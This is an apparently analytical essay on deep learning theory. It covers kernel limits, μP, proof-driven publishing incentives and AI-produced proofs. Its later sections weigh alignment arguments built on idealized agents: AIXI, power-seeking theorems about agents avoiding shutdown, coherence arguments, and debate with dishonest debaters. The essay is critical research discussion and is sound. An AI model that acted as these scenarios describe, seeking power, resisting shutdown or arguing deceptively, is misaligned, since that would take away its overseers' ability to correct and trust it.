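Even where fine-tuning is nearly linear, its kernel comes from a model that has already learned its features, whereas the kernel in the original theorem comes from random weights and contains nothing learned from data. The fine-tuning kernel can explain how the model uses these features for a new task, but not how it acquired them.

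### Where μP came from

According to the historical claim, kernel theory led to the feature-learning limits, especially μP, the scheme that lets developers copy learning rates from small models to large ones. The dates complicate this claim, because the papers that introduced mean-field scaling for two-layer networks appeared in 2018, the same year as the neural tangent kernel paper by Jacot and colleagues. So the scaling that made feature learning possible did not come from the failure of the kernel limit.

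A second, older line of work began in 2016, when researchers at Google Brain, including Ben Poole and Samuel Schoenholz, studied how signals pass forwards and gradients pass backwards through wide random networks. They found that the neurons' inputs become Gaussian at infinite width, so a simple formula gives each layer's covariances from those of the layer before. This work is also called mean-field theory, although it does not describe training. Greg Yang, who later developed μP with Edward Hu and others, worked with Schoenholz. Yang's Tensor Programs, a general method for calculating infinite-width limits, grew out of this research.

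The main ingredients of μP therefore existed without the kernel papers, and someone would probably have combined them anyway. But the kernel did play a part. Yang's second Tensor Programs paper, in 2020, used it as a test case for the method, deriving the neural tangent kernel for a wide range of architectures. Yang and Hu's paper on feature learning, later in the same series, classified limits as either kernel limits or feature-learning limits.

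Kernel theory also made the problem with the standard scaling unusually clear. A one-neuron network can learn a single neuron from far fewer examples than a kernel needs. So adding neurons seems to make a network worse at this task until one changes the scaling, as Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out. Without the kernel results, theorists might have had the right scaling but a weaker argument for using it.

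### A sceptic's change of mind

In April 2026 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Quick Paper Review*, a sceptical review of the case made by Simon and colleagues. Chan argued that deep learning theory had mostly explained known results and had few practical successes. Chan's notable exception was the scaling of settings such as the learning rate, with μP as the standard example, but Chan wrote that one could also find these rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model. In a reply to a comment, Chan added that simple models of how networks store many features at once had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

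Chan partly retracted this view a few days later, after talking to other researchers and rereading older papers. Chan had thought of μP as mainly the achievement of one brilliant person and had missed its roots in work on signal propagation, perhaps because two lines of research share the name "mean-field theory". After learning this history, Chan came to see the field as a tradition whose results build on each other and whose predictions have succeeded in practice. Chan still thought that a full theory of why networks generalize was far from established.

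This change of mind supports kernel theory less than it might seem to. Chan still called the kernel work beautiful but said it does not describe how networks learn. Chan credited mean-field theory and Tensor Programs instead, and would now recommend them to mathematically minded newcomers. The retraction also did not answer the objection that a toy model is enough to derive μP's rules. If it is, most of the heavier mathematics was unnecessary for the practical result, though it may still be needed to prove that the rules work for many architectures.

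### Telling a stepping stone from a detour

A stepping stone should leave tools that people use after they have given up the original limit. Coming before a better theory is not enough, since almost any abandoned theory does that. The neural tangent kernel does well by this standard because it can be defined for any network at any stage of training. Researchers have used it to measure when features stop changing and to analyse fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues also mention its use in data attribution, which estimates how particular training examples affected a model's output and so is close to what the kernel measures by definition.

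A stepping stone should also lead to more precise questions. In 2017, theorists asked why large networks train successfully and predict well. After the kernel papers, they could ask which scalings allow features to change, and how many fewer examples a network needs when they do. Theorists have answered these questions precisely in some models.

How a theory fails also matters. The kernel limit failed because it keeps hidden representations fixed, and the calculation that shows this also shows which factor of $n$ to change. The failure of a convergence theorem that requires $10^{28}$ neurons is less useful. That number is far too large, but we can't tell from it whether the proof overestimates how many neurons are needed or the network works for some other reason.

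Judging the claim also means considering how much time researchers spent on kernel theory. Chizat and colleagues had questioned the kernel regime by the end of 2018, and by the end of 2019 researchers had proved that kernels are inefficient at learning even single neurons. Much of the later work on convergence reduced the required width from one impractical power of $m$ to a smaller one, and μP did not depend on these bounds. That part of the literature looks most like a detour, though it may have been a fairly short one, since most of the convergence papers that Munteanu and colleagues list date from 2018 and 2019. Nobody has measured the total effort, and nobody can know what the same people would have discovered if they had worked on mean-field limits instead.

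## Separating what can be proved from what needs explaining

Theorists kept improving convergence bounds for the kernel regime after others had shown how inefficiently kernels learn. A common explanation is that they studied this regime because they could prove theorems about it. That would not make any of the theorems false, but it would mean that the number of papers about a limit is weak evidence of how well the limit describes real networks.

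### The argument over alchemy

In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht won an award at NIPS for an older paper on random features. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers relied on tricks that worked well but that nobody understood, such as batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations during training.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that useful inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also argued that insisting on theory had done harm, because the field abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods that were guaranteed to converge, even though the networks often worked well. He compared this to looking for lost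 car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help," and in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) he and Recht explained that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematical theory. They wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would help people understand the methods they used.

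In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that engineers should not restrict themselves to methods they can analyse. But he argued that someone who wants understanding, rather than a working solution, can sensibly start with the cases that theory can handle and then extend the theory to others.

LeCun was criticizing people who chose methods based on whether they could analyse them. A theorist can study the kernel limit without recommending that anyone train networks that way, so Barak's defence applies. However, that defence depends on the theory extending to new behaviour. Finite-width corrections and feature-learning limits did extend it, but most of the later width bounds only improved the description of a regime that theorists had already solved.

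### How a demand for proofs selects results

The street-light effect can arise without bad faith. If reviewers of theory papers expect proofs, and proofs need assumptions that make the mathematics manageable, published results will mostly cover cases where those assumptions hold. Researchers who expect this will also choose questions that suit those assumptions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose theorists consider 1,000 questions. Of these, 200 involve convenient assumptions, such as a fixed kernel, and 800 involve realistic ones. Answers would be relevant to practice for 10 per cent of the convenient questions and 50 per cent of the realistic ones. Theorists can prove an answer to 60 per cent of the convenient questions but only 3 per cent of the realistic ones, and journals publish only proofs. Within each group, answers to relevant questions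 are as easy to prove as answers to irrelevant ones.

| Invented numbers | Convenient | Realistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions considered | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Questions that bear on practice | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Published proofs | 120 | 24 | 144 |
| Published proofs that bear on practice | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Relevant work makes up 42 per cent of the questions but only 17 per cent of the publications, although every theorem is correct and no reviewer prefers irrelevant work. The share falls because theorists succeed more often on questions with convenient assumptions than on those without them, so a fifth of the questions produce five sixths of the papers. If the success rate were 60 per cent for both kinds of question, the relevant share would stay at 42 per cent.

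This filter favours whatever is provable, including unwelcome results. Yehudai and Shamir's proof that kernels can need exponentially many features to learn one neuron appeared in 2019, when research on the kernel regime was growing fastest. A field that rewards proofs can therefore still discover a regime's limits, but it is more likely to neglect questions on which nobody can prove anything.

### Evidence about reviewers and readers

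Some authors may also add mathematics that has little to do with their main claims. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call this "mathiness" in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, borrowing the term from the economist Paul Romer. Early in Lipton's PhD, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of depth. Steinhardt admits that a theoretical discussion he included in a 2015 paper had limited relevance to the paper's algorithm.

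The paper that introduced the optimizer Adam included a convergence theorem for convex losses, although it was mainly about non-convex problems such as training neural networks. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong. Adam remained popular, which suggests that few of its users had relied on the theorem.

By contrast, the proofs of the main kernel theorems do establish the stated results. But a question that Lipton and Steinhardt suggest researchers ask themselves is useful here too: would you rely on this explanation to make a prediction or get a system to work? When Wenger and colleagues relied on the kernel formula for exploration, a well-chosen constant worked much better.

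Lipton and Steinhardt present their account of the causes as speculation, and there is little direct evidence that reviewers reward proofs. The closest experiment is in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012), which asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge two research abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. Adding a meaningless equation to an abstract tended to raise its rating. But Eriksson did not find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who are more like the reviewers of machine learning papers.

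Conference data do not settle the matter either. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 submissions to ICLR, another large machine learning conference. In 2026, ICLR accepted 34.9 per cent of papers on gradient descent and 32.9 per cent of those on bandits, both theory-heavy topics, compared with 28.5 per cent overall. However, it also accepted 37.5 per cent of papers on test-time scaling, a new and mostly empirical topic. The study did not count theorems. An earlier analysis of ICLR reviews, *What Makes a Scientific Paper be Accepted for Publication?* (Fytas, Rizos and Specia, 2021), found that originality, clarity and substance were the main qualities behind recommendations to accept.

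*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) reports that machine learning papers with more proofs took less time to reproduce, up to about one proof for every two pages. This is only a correlation, but it is some evidence against the idea that most proofs are decoration.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) looked at about 96,000 results in a sample of mathematics papers and found that later papers cited only 8.5 per cent of them by number. The true rate of use is higher, since authors often cite a whole paper or use a result without giving its number.

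None of these studies compares otherwise similar machine learning papers with and without proofs, so the claim that reviewers reward proofs rests mostly on insiders' reports. In *Some thoughts on theoretical research in 2026*, Devic (2026), who worked on learning theory, recalls small groups of researchers applying the same "bag of tricks" to problems that differed only in simple parameters. Devic also says that successful candidates for academic jobs usually needed many ordinary papers as well as a few very good ones.

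### Asking more of an explanation

If the filter is the problem, one remedy is to judge theory by something besides its proofs. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, propose asking whether an explanation is useful beyond the case it was invented for. They focus on surprising effects that rarely trouble practitioners, such as double descent and grokking. In grokking, a network starts to predict well on new data long after it has fitted its training data.

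One parody of a bad explanation involves rounding the parameters of trained networks to whole numbers and counting the primes. The count tracked test performance in one example of double descent and one of grokking, so it could be said to explain both, but nobody would expect it to predict anything else. Double descent itself, by contrast, led researchers to reconsider the general rule that prediction eventually gets worse as a model becomes more complex.

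Jeffares and van der Schaar also point out that we already have a perfectly accurate description of any network in the full list of calculations it performs. We can use it to predict every output and every training step, but we learn almost nothing general from it. A more realistic theory is therefore not necessarily a better explanation, and some idealization is usually needed.

One objection is that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that researchers and funders already make such estimates when they choose projects. But their test does not fully prevent researchers from choosing questions because they are easy to analyze. The kernel limit is a broad theory, with consequences for many architectures and datasets, and its main weakness is that ordinary training often leaves the regime it describes.

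*Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) addresses this weakness more directly. Under its proposal, theorists can develop an idea in a simplified setting, but they must then state its "signature", a measurable pattern that should appear in modern models if the idea is right. Finally, they must test for that pattern in an experiment, with controls in which it should be absent. A small experiment can be enough, so the approach would also help researchers without much computing power. Diaz-Rodriguez says reviewers currently apply a "complexity premium" by treating intricate theory and large models as signs of depth.

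For example, a theory of a single attention layer might suggest that language models stay closer to a prompt's topic when the prompt is longer. The signature would be that prompt and output become more similar as prompts get longer. An older type of network without attention would serve as the control. Diaz-Rodriguez accepts that some theory is worth doing purely as mathematics, and asks for signatures only when a theory is supposed to explain modern models.

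### Testing the kernel example

Diaz-Rodriguez uses the neural tangent kernel as one of three examples. The idea is that a wide network trains like a model with a fixed kernel. The proposed signature is that a modern network's predictions and loss closely match those of its linearization early in training. The match should improve with width and fade as the features change. The experiment is Lee and colleagues' 2019 comparison of networks with their linearizations.

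Early agreement is weak evidence for this idea, because almost any smooth model would show it. A linearization is a first-order Taylor expansion, which is always accurate close enough to its starting point. The one-parameter model used earlier to illustrate lazy training, $h(w) = w^2 - 1$, makes this clear. If it starts at $w = 1$ and trains towards an output of 1 with very small steps, then in suitable units of time

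$$h(t) = \tanh t, \qquad h_{\text{lin}}(t) = 1 - e^{-t}, \qquad \frac{K(t)}{K(0)} = 1 + \tanh t$$

| Time | Model's output | Linearization's output | Kernel relative to its start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.00 |

The two models' outputs agree early in training and again at the end, when both have fitted the example, even though the kernel has doubled by then. A useful comparison therefore has to include the kernel or inputs outside the training set.

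Agreement early in training also cannot distinguish the kernel limit from its main alternative, the mean-field limit, because wide mean-field and standard networks start training with the same kernel. In the earlier linear example, the mean-field kernel has grown by only 0.5 per cent when the output is a tenth of the way to its target, and by 41 per cent at the end of training.

In ordinary training, the period of agreement may be very short, because Fort and colleagues and Vyas and colleagues both measured the kernel improving within the first few epochs. Early agreement therefore supports a claim about the beginning of training, but much of what makes the trained network accurate comes later.

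The prediction about width is a better test. Under the standard scaling, the gap at the end of training between a network and its linearization should shrink as the network gets wider, while under mean-field scaling it need not. The experiments by Lee and colleagues support the prediction for the standard scaling, since some networks stayed close to their linearizations throughout training. Mean-field networks of the same widths would be a good control.

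The signature is hard to refute as stated, because its defenders can always reply to a critic who finds disagreement that the features have moved. A more precise version would specify in advance how long the agreement should last at a given width and learning rate. Diaz-Rodriguez's own guidelines call for this kind of detail, so the problem is with the example, not the general proposal.

### When proofs become cheap

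AI systems are now changing the incentives by making proofs much faster and cheaper to produce. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (2026), the machine learning theorists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth describe using AI agents to write a mathematical paper in three weeks, when it would normally have taken months. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, reports that AI systems produced acceptable solutions to seven out of ten problems in the second round of First Proof, a test on unpublished research problems, for tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. OpenAI then solved ten problems, each for less than $2,000, where there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that the company did not say how much it had spent on failed attempts.

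Devic and co-authors posed an open problem at a learning theory conference in 2024. An 18-year-old later sent them a proof, and GPT-5.6 could apparently solve the problem from a single prompt. Devic expects many routine variations on known theorems to lose their value as publications, and thinks choosing problems well will matter more.

Making proofs easier to produce could weaken the street-light effect or strengthen it. In the invented example, suppose AI raises the share of questions theorists can answer to 95 per cent under convenient assumptions and 40 per cent under realistic ones. Relevant work then rises from 17 to 35 per cent of publications. But easier proofs also make it easier to publish variations, so theorists might pose five times as many questions that use convenient assumptions.

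| Invented numbers | Published proofs | Bear on practice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive proofs | 144 | 24 | 17% |
| Cheap proofs, same questions | 510 | 179 | 35% |
| Cheap proofs, five times as many convenient questions | 1,270 | 255 | 20% |

In the last case there are more relevant results than ever, but a reader has to go through five papers to find one. Tao expects the same problem across mathematics, with proofs arriving faster than people can check, explain and absorb them. He recommends giving less credit for proving something first, and more for explaining results and working them into a field's standard theory. One suggested rule is not to publish a result unless its authors can give a clear, expert talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof.

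The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) warns that research questions may get priority because they suit automated mathematics, rather than because experts think they are important. AI systems can also help choose the assumptions. *VALG* (2026) presents a system for machine learning theory that may revise a problem's formulation as well as its proof. This could help theorists find the right question, but it could also replace a hard question with an easier one. The system keeps each set of assumptions in a separate branch, so such a change is at least visible.

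Reviewers will therefore need to examine a theorem's assumptions more closely. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, argues that when AI produces proofs and computers verify them, people still have to read the theorem's claims and hypotheses. The hypotheses of the kernel theorems include a choice of scaling and a dataset that stays fixed as width grows. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from these hypotheses, but not that they suit a real network.

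Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, suggests that papers should explain why their authors chose a problem and which steps limit the result. For a limit theorem, this would mean saying which assumptions the proof needs and which only made it easier. Theorists could then use AI to try removing the second kind. Some assumptions would still be hard to replace, because a theorem about natural images or text needs a mathematical description of such data, and finding an accurate one takes measurement as well as proof.

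## Judging alignment arguments that assume optimal or unlimited agents

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also use unrealistic limits. They often study agents that have unlimited computing power or always choose the best possible action. Some researchers use these agents to predict what very capable systems will do. Others treat them as a worst case to guard against, or as a target for designing safer systems. An ideal agent can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, so we have to apply the checks to each use separately.

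### An agent with unlimited computation

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, the best-known unlimited agent, as a combination of two theories. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act if it knows the probability of each possible environment. Solomonoff's theory of induction supplies these probabilities when they are unknown. It treats every computer program as a possible environment and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler environments count for more.

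At each step $i$, the agent takes an action $a_i$ and receives an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$. AIXI chooses its action at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\left(r_k+\dots+r_m\right)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $m$ is the final step and $U$ is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The last sum covers every program $q$ that outputs exactly those observations and rewards when given the actions. The alternating sums and maximums average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each later step.

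Suppose, for example, that only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If going left earns 1 under the shorter program and nothing under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.89. If going right earns nothing under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one, its expected reward is 1.11. AIXI therefore goes right, although it will probably get nothing.

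No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs. Hutter also defined a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which limits programs to length $l$ and running time $t$ per step. It still has to consider about $2^l$ programs, or roughly $10^{30}$ if $l = 100$. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI more a formal definition than an algorithm.

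AIXI is optimal only on average. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected total reward across all computable environments weighted in this way, but another agent can do better in a particular environment. The weights depend on the choice of $U$, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. If translating a program adds 100 bits to its length, the environment's weight changes by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

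More data often makes this choice less important, but not always. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic" prior, studied by Jan Leike and Hutter, that makes the agent strongly believe it will never receive another reward if it departs from some arbitrary policy. As long as that policy yields some reward, the agent may follow it forever and never discover that this belief is false. So even with unlimited computation, AIXI's behaviour depends on its prior, which the phrase "unlimited intelligence" doesn't specify.

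### The case for unbounded analysis

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early alignment research organization, often studied problems as if computing power were unlimited. The main reason, according to the reference page *unbounded analysis*, is that if we couldn't solve a problem even with an unlimited computer, we don't yet understand what a solution would have to do.

Its main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must contain a person. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because one position does not determine the next the way one step of a calculation does. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. The program was far too slow to run, and it took another 47 years and several new ideas before a computer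 beat the world champion. But unlike Poe, Shannon knew what a chess program had to do.

By this standard, alignment is at an earlier stage than chess was in 1950, because nobody knows how to write a safe and helpful AI even with unlimited computing power. AIXI helped make this difficulty precise. It completely specifies an agent that maximizes a reward signal, so researchers could state exactly how the agent's goal differs from what its designers want.

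But removing a system's constraints can also hide the problem we need to solve. Shannon's unlimited chess program can search to the end of the game, so it never has to judge whether a position is promising. A practical program needs that judgement, and we learn little about how to build it from studying the perfect player. The kernel limit similarly leaves out feature learning.

MIRI's work on self-modification ran into this difficulty too. The aim was to describe an agent that can build a successor with the same goals. An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate its successor and check what it does, but only if the agent is larger than the successor, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last. MIRI therefore required the agent to approve a successor without predicting its exact actions. It then studied agents that prove theorems about their successors. This approach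 exposed a real difficulty, but it may also have created new ones that agents reasoning with probabilities would not have.

AIXI computes its actions from outside the environment, so it also leaves out the problem that a real agent's actions can damage the hardware it runs on. *unbounded analysis* gives the example of an agent dropping an anvil on its own head, and points out that no complete solution exists for such agents even with unlimited computing power. Adding a term for "the value of all effects on the agent itself" to the decision rule would not solve the problem unless someone specified how to calculate it.

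I think analyzing unlimited agents is a sound way to find out what we don't understand. That does not make an unlimited agent a good model of a limited one. Practical systems need to find shortcuts, and which shortcuts they use may determine how they behave.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that intelligent agents with very different goals would tend to gather resources and resist being switched off, because these actions help with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this for optimal agents.

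Their setting is a finite Markov decision process. At each step, the agent knows which of a finite number of states it is in and chooses an action that determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. Each state $s$ has a reward $R(s)$, and a reward $t$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. A policy specifies an action for every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher total discounted reward. The highest total from state $s$ is $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$.

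Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The average is over possible reward functions. For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent cares almost entirely about its final state. If it can choose among $k$ final states, its power is the expected maximum of $k$ random numbers, or $k/(k+1)$. This is 0.5 for an agent that is already switched off and 0.99 for one that can choose among 99 final states.

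The theorems about optimal actions work by counting reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the method with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes:

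| Reward for death | Reward for cherry | Reward for apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal for four of the six. The general theorem covers every way to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and the first set contains a copy of the second. Then, for an agent that maximizes its average reward over time, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave. If there are 99 other final states and all the rewards differ, shutdown is optimal for 1 per cent of the rearrangements.

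How strong the tendency is depends on how much the agent cares about the future. In an example from Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an agent can take candy immediately and keep it forever, or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Let $C$ be the reward for candy, $W$ the reward for waiting and $M$ the larger of the other two. Candy is the better choice if

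$$C > (1-\gamma)W + \gamma M$$

If all the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, $W$ is 1/2 on average and $M$ is 2/3. Waiting is therefore optimal with probability $1/2 + \gamma/6$. The probability rises from 50 per cent for an agent that ignores the future to 67 per cent for one that cares almost only about the future.

Being optimal does not by definition mean seeking power. Turner and colleagues give an example with random rewards in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The second move is optimal twice as often as the first, because the first is usually a detour.

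They also show that the idealization can reverse a comparison. Suppose a state on the left gives easy access to two final states. A state on the right gives access to three, but two of them can each be reached only by taking one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With random rewards, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that never finds the two hidden actions has a power of only 1/2 on the right, so it has more power on the left. Similarly, an optimal policy can pick the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a ticket buyer has the power to win.

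### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues wrote that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, though they expected the main conclusions to generalize. In May 2023, Turner added a much more critical note to the blog post. He wrote that the post's narrow technical claims are correct, but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

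This criticism goes deeper than the objection that trained systems are not quite optimal. If a system tried to maximize its reward but made mistakes, more training might bring it closer to the ideal, and we could try to estimate the remaining gap. But reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to adjust a network's weights. The network may end up with a goal other than the reward, or with nothing we could usefully call a goal. For example, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys. In new settings with many keys, the agent collected the keys and ignored the chests. We could not have predicted this from the optimal policy for the original reward, however accurately we calculated it.

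The counting argument might still apply to the goals a system actually learns, if the system plans towards them competently, but then we need to know which goals training tends to produce. Suppose that training makes each of the two orders that favour death in the Pac-Man table ten times as likely as each of the others. Death is then optimal with probability 20/24, or 83 per cent, even though most of the orders favour survival. Turner and colleagues recognized that some rearrangements may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

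Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the count also depends on how one describes shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If there are 1,000 such states and two other final states, a Dreamland state is best for 99.8 per cent of rearrangements. By the same reasoning, most optimal agents would now choose to be harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, since they are all much like being switched off. But then we have to consider what agents value, and cannot just count states.

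Thorstad also separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help most people with their goals, but most would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. The theorems support the first claim in their idealized setting. The third claim needs more evidence about how an agent's other values would limit its pursuit of power.

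Thorstad is less convincing on whether training will supply such values. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give people tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent. The general point still holds, because good behaviour in a trained system need not come from a random choice among all possible rearrangements.

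### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli tried to remove the idealization by replacing optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings, such as a reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

For example, suppose a procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and makes Pac-Man die if the number is 1 and survive otherwise. It optimizes nothing, yet five of its six settings lead to survival. In general, if each setting that leads to outcome set $A$ has $n$ rearrangements that lead to set $B$, and all of these rearrangements are different, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to $B$ as to $A$. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

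Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they consider five possible first actions, one of which is moving down. For an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four actions as favour moving down. They also argue that more powerful training methods will be easier to retarget, since people want to train useful systems for many tasks. If so, the tendency to keep options open should get stronger as training methods improve.

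In Luo and Chua's terms, this is a successful de-idealization of one assumption. The theorem no longer assumes an optimal agent, and it covers procedures that we could never analyse in full. But it counts settings without establishing how likely each one is, so the Dreamland objection still applies. For learned policies, the prediction in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) holds only to the extent that the policies optimize the reward they were trained on. Turner questions this assumption in a later note. Researchers could test the prediction by training many systems with different rewards and counting how many avoid shutdown.

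### Coherence arguments

The power-seeking arguments assume that an agent has consistent goals. Coherence arguments are meant to justify this assumption by showing that inconsistent agents end up worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A, which leaves it with what it started with and three pennies poorer. Theorems about choice show that an agent satisfying certain consistency conditions behaves as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function.

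*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) notes that people often conclude from this that systems with some goals may become more strongly goal-directed over time. This prediction requires a process that removes inconsistencies in the system's preferences. Among 1,000 options there are about 166 million groups of three, and any of them could contain a preference cycle. An agent with limited computing power has no reason to check them all, especially if nobody offers the trades that would exploit them. It could also avoid losing out in such trades by refusing to buy back anything it has given up.

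A perfectly coherent agent doesn't have to want power. For example, a program that answers "no" to every question maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to answering "no" and 0 to anything else. The coherence theorems don't specify the utility function, so anyone claiming that coherent agents will care about distant outcomes or resources needs a separate argument.

### Debate as a design target

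Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei used ideal agents for a different purpose in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They proposed training two AI systems to argue for different answers while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. They wanted a game in which honesty is the best strategy, so that better play would lead to better answers.

The judge follows only one line of argument, but under optimal play this line is evidence about all the others. If a debate has 20 turns with ten possible statements at each, there are $10^{20}$ possible debates, but the judge hears only 20 statements. The opponent can choose a line that exposes the error if the first debater's answer is wrong, but has no winning line if the answer is right and every objection to it has a good reply.

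In complexity theory, a judge limited to an amount of computation that is polynomial in the size of the question can settle any question in the class NP by checking a single piece of submitted evidence. If the judge instead hears a debate between optimal players, they can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the connection as a promising analogy, which seems right, since human judges are not reliable algorithms.

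Debaters with limited computing power may not be able to play optimally. If an honest debater has to make ten correct replies and finds each one with 95 per cent probability, it gets through the whole debate only about 60 per cent of the time. A dishonest debater could also build a long argument with one false step that is very hard to find. An optimal opponent would find the step at once, so this problem does not appear in the original theorem.

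*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) limits the computing time that the honest debater needs. In the protocols it studies, the debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that stays within this limit and wins with at least a fixed probability against any strategy the dishonest debater uses, including strategies that exceed the limit.

This combination is a good use of an ideal agent because only the opponent is unlimited, and a protocol that withstands an unlimited liar also withstands a weaker one. Assuming an unlimited helper is much less safe, because a protocol that works with such a helper may fail with a weaker one. The original complexity result assumes optimal play on both sides, which is realistic about the danger from the liar but overstates the honest debater's ability.

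Some proposals from 2025 rest on asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as training approaches the best possible play. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving outlined a safety argument for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The argument requires that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest while in use, and that its work can tolerate some errors. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a protocol in which an honest debater needs only about as much computation as its opponent, if certain stability assumptions hold.

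As with a limit in width, applying such a guarantee to a particular system requires a rate of convergence. Suppose the share of dishonest answers after $T$ training debates were $10/\sqrt{T}$. It would be 1 per cent after a million debates and 0.1 per cent after 100 million, when a million answers would still include about 1,000 dishonest ones. That might be acceptable for research that other people check, but not if a single dishonest answer could cause a disaster. Training might also never approach the best play, for example if the system never tries the strategies it would need to learn.

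### Whether capable systems become more coherent

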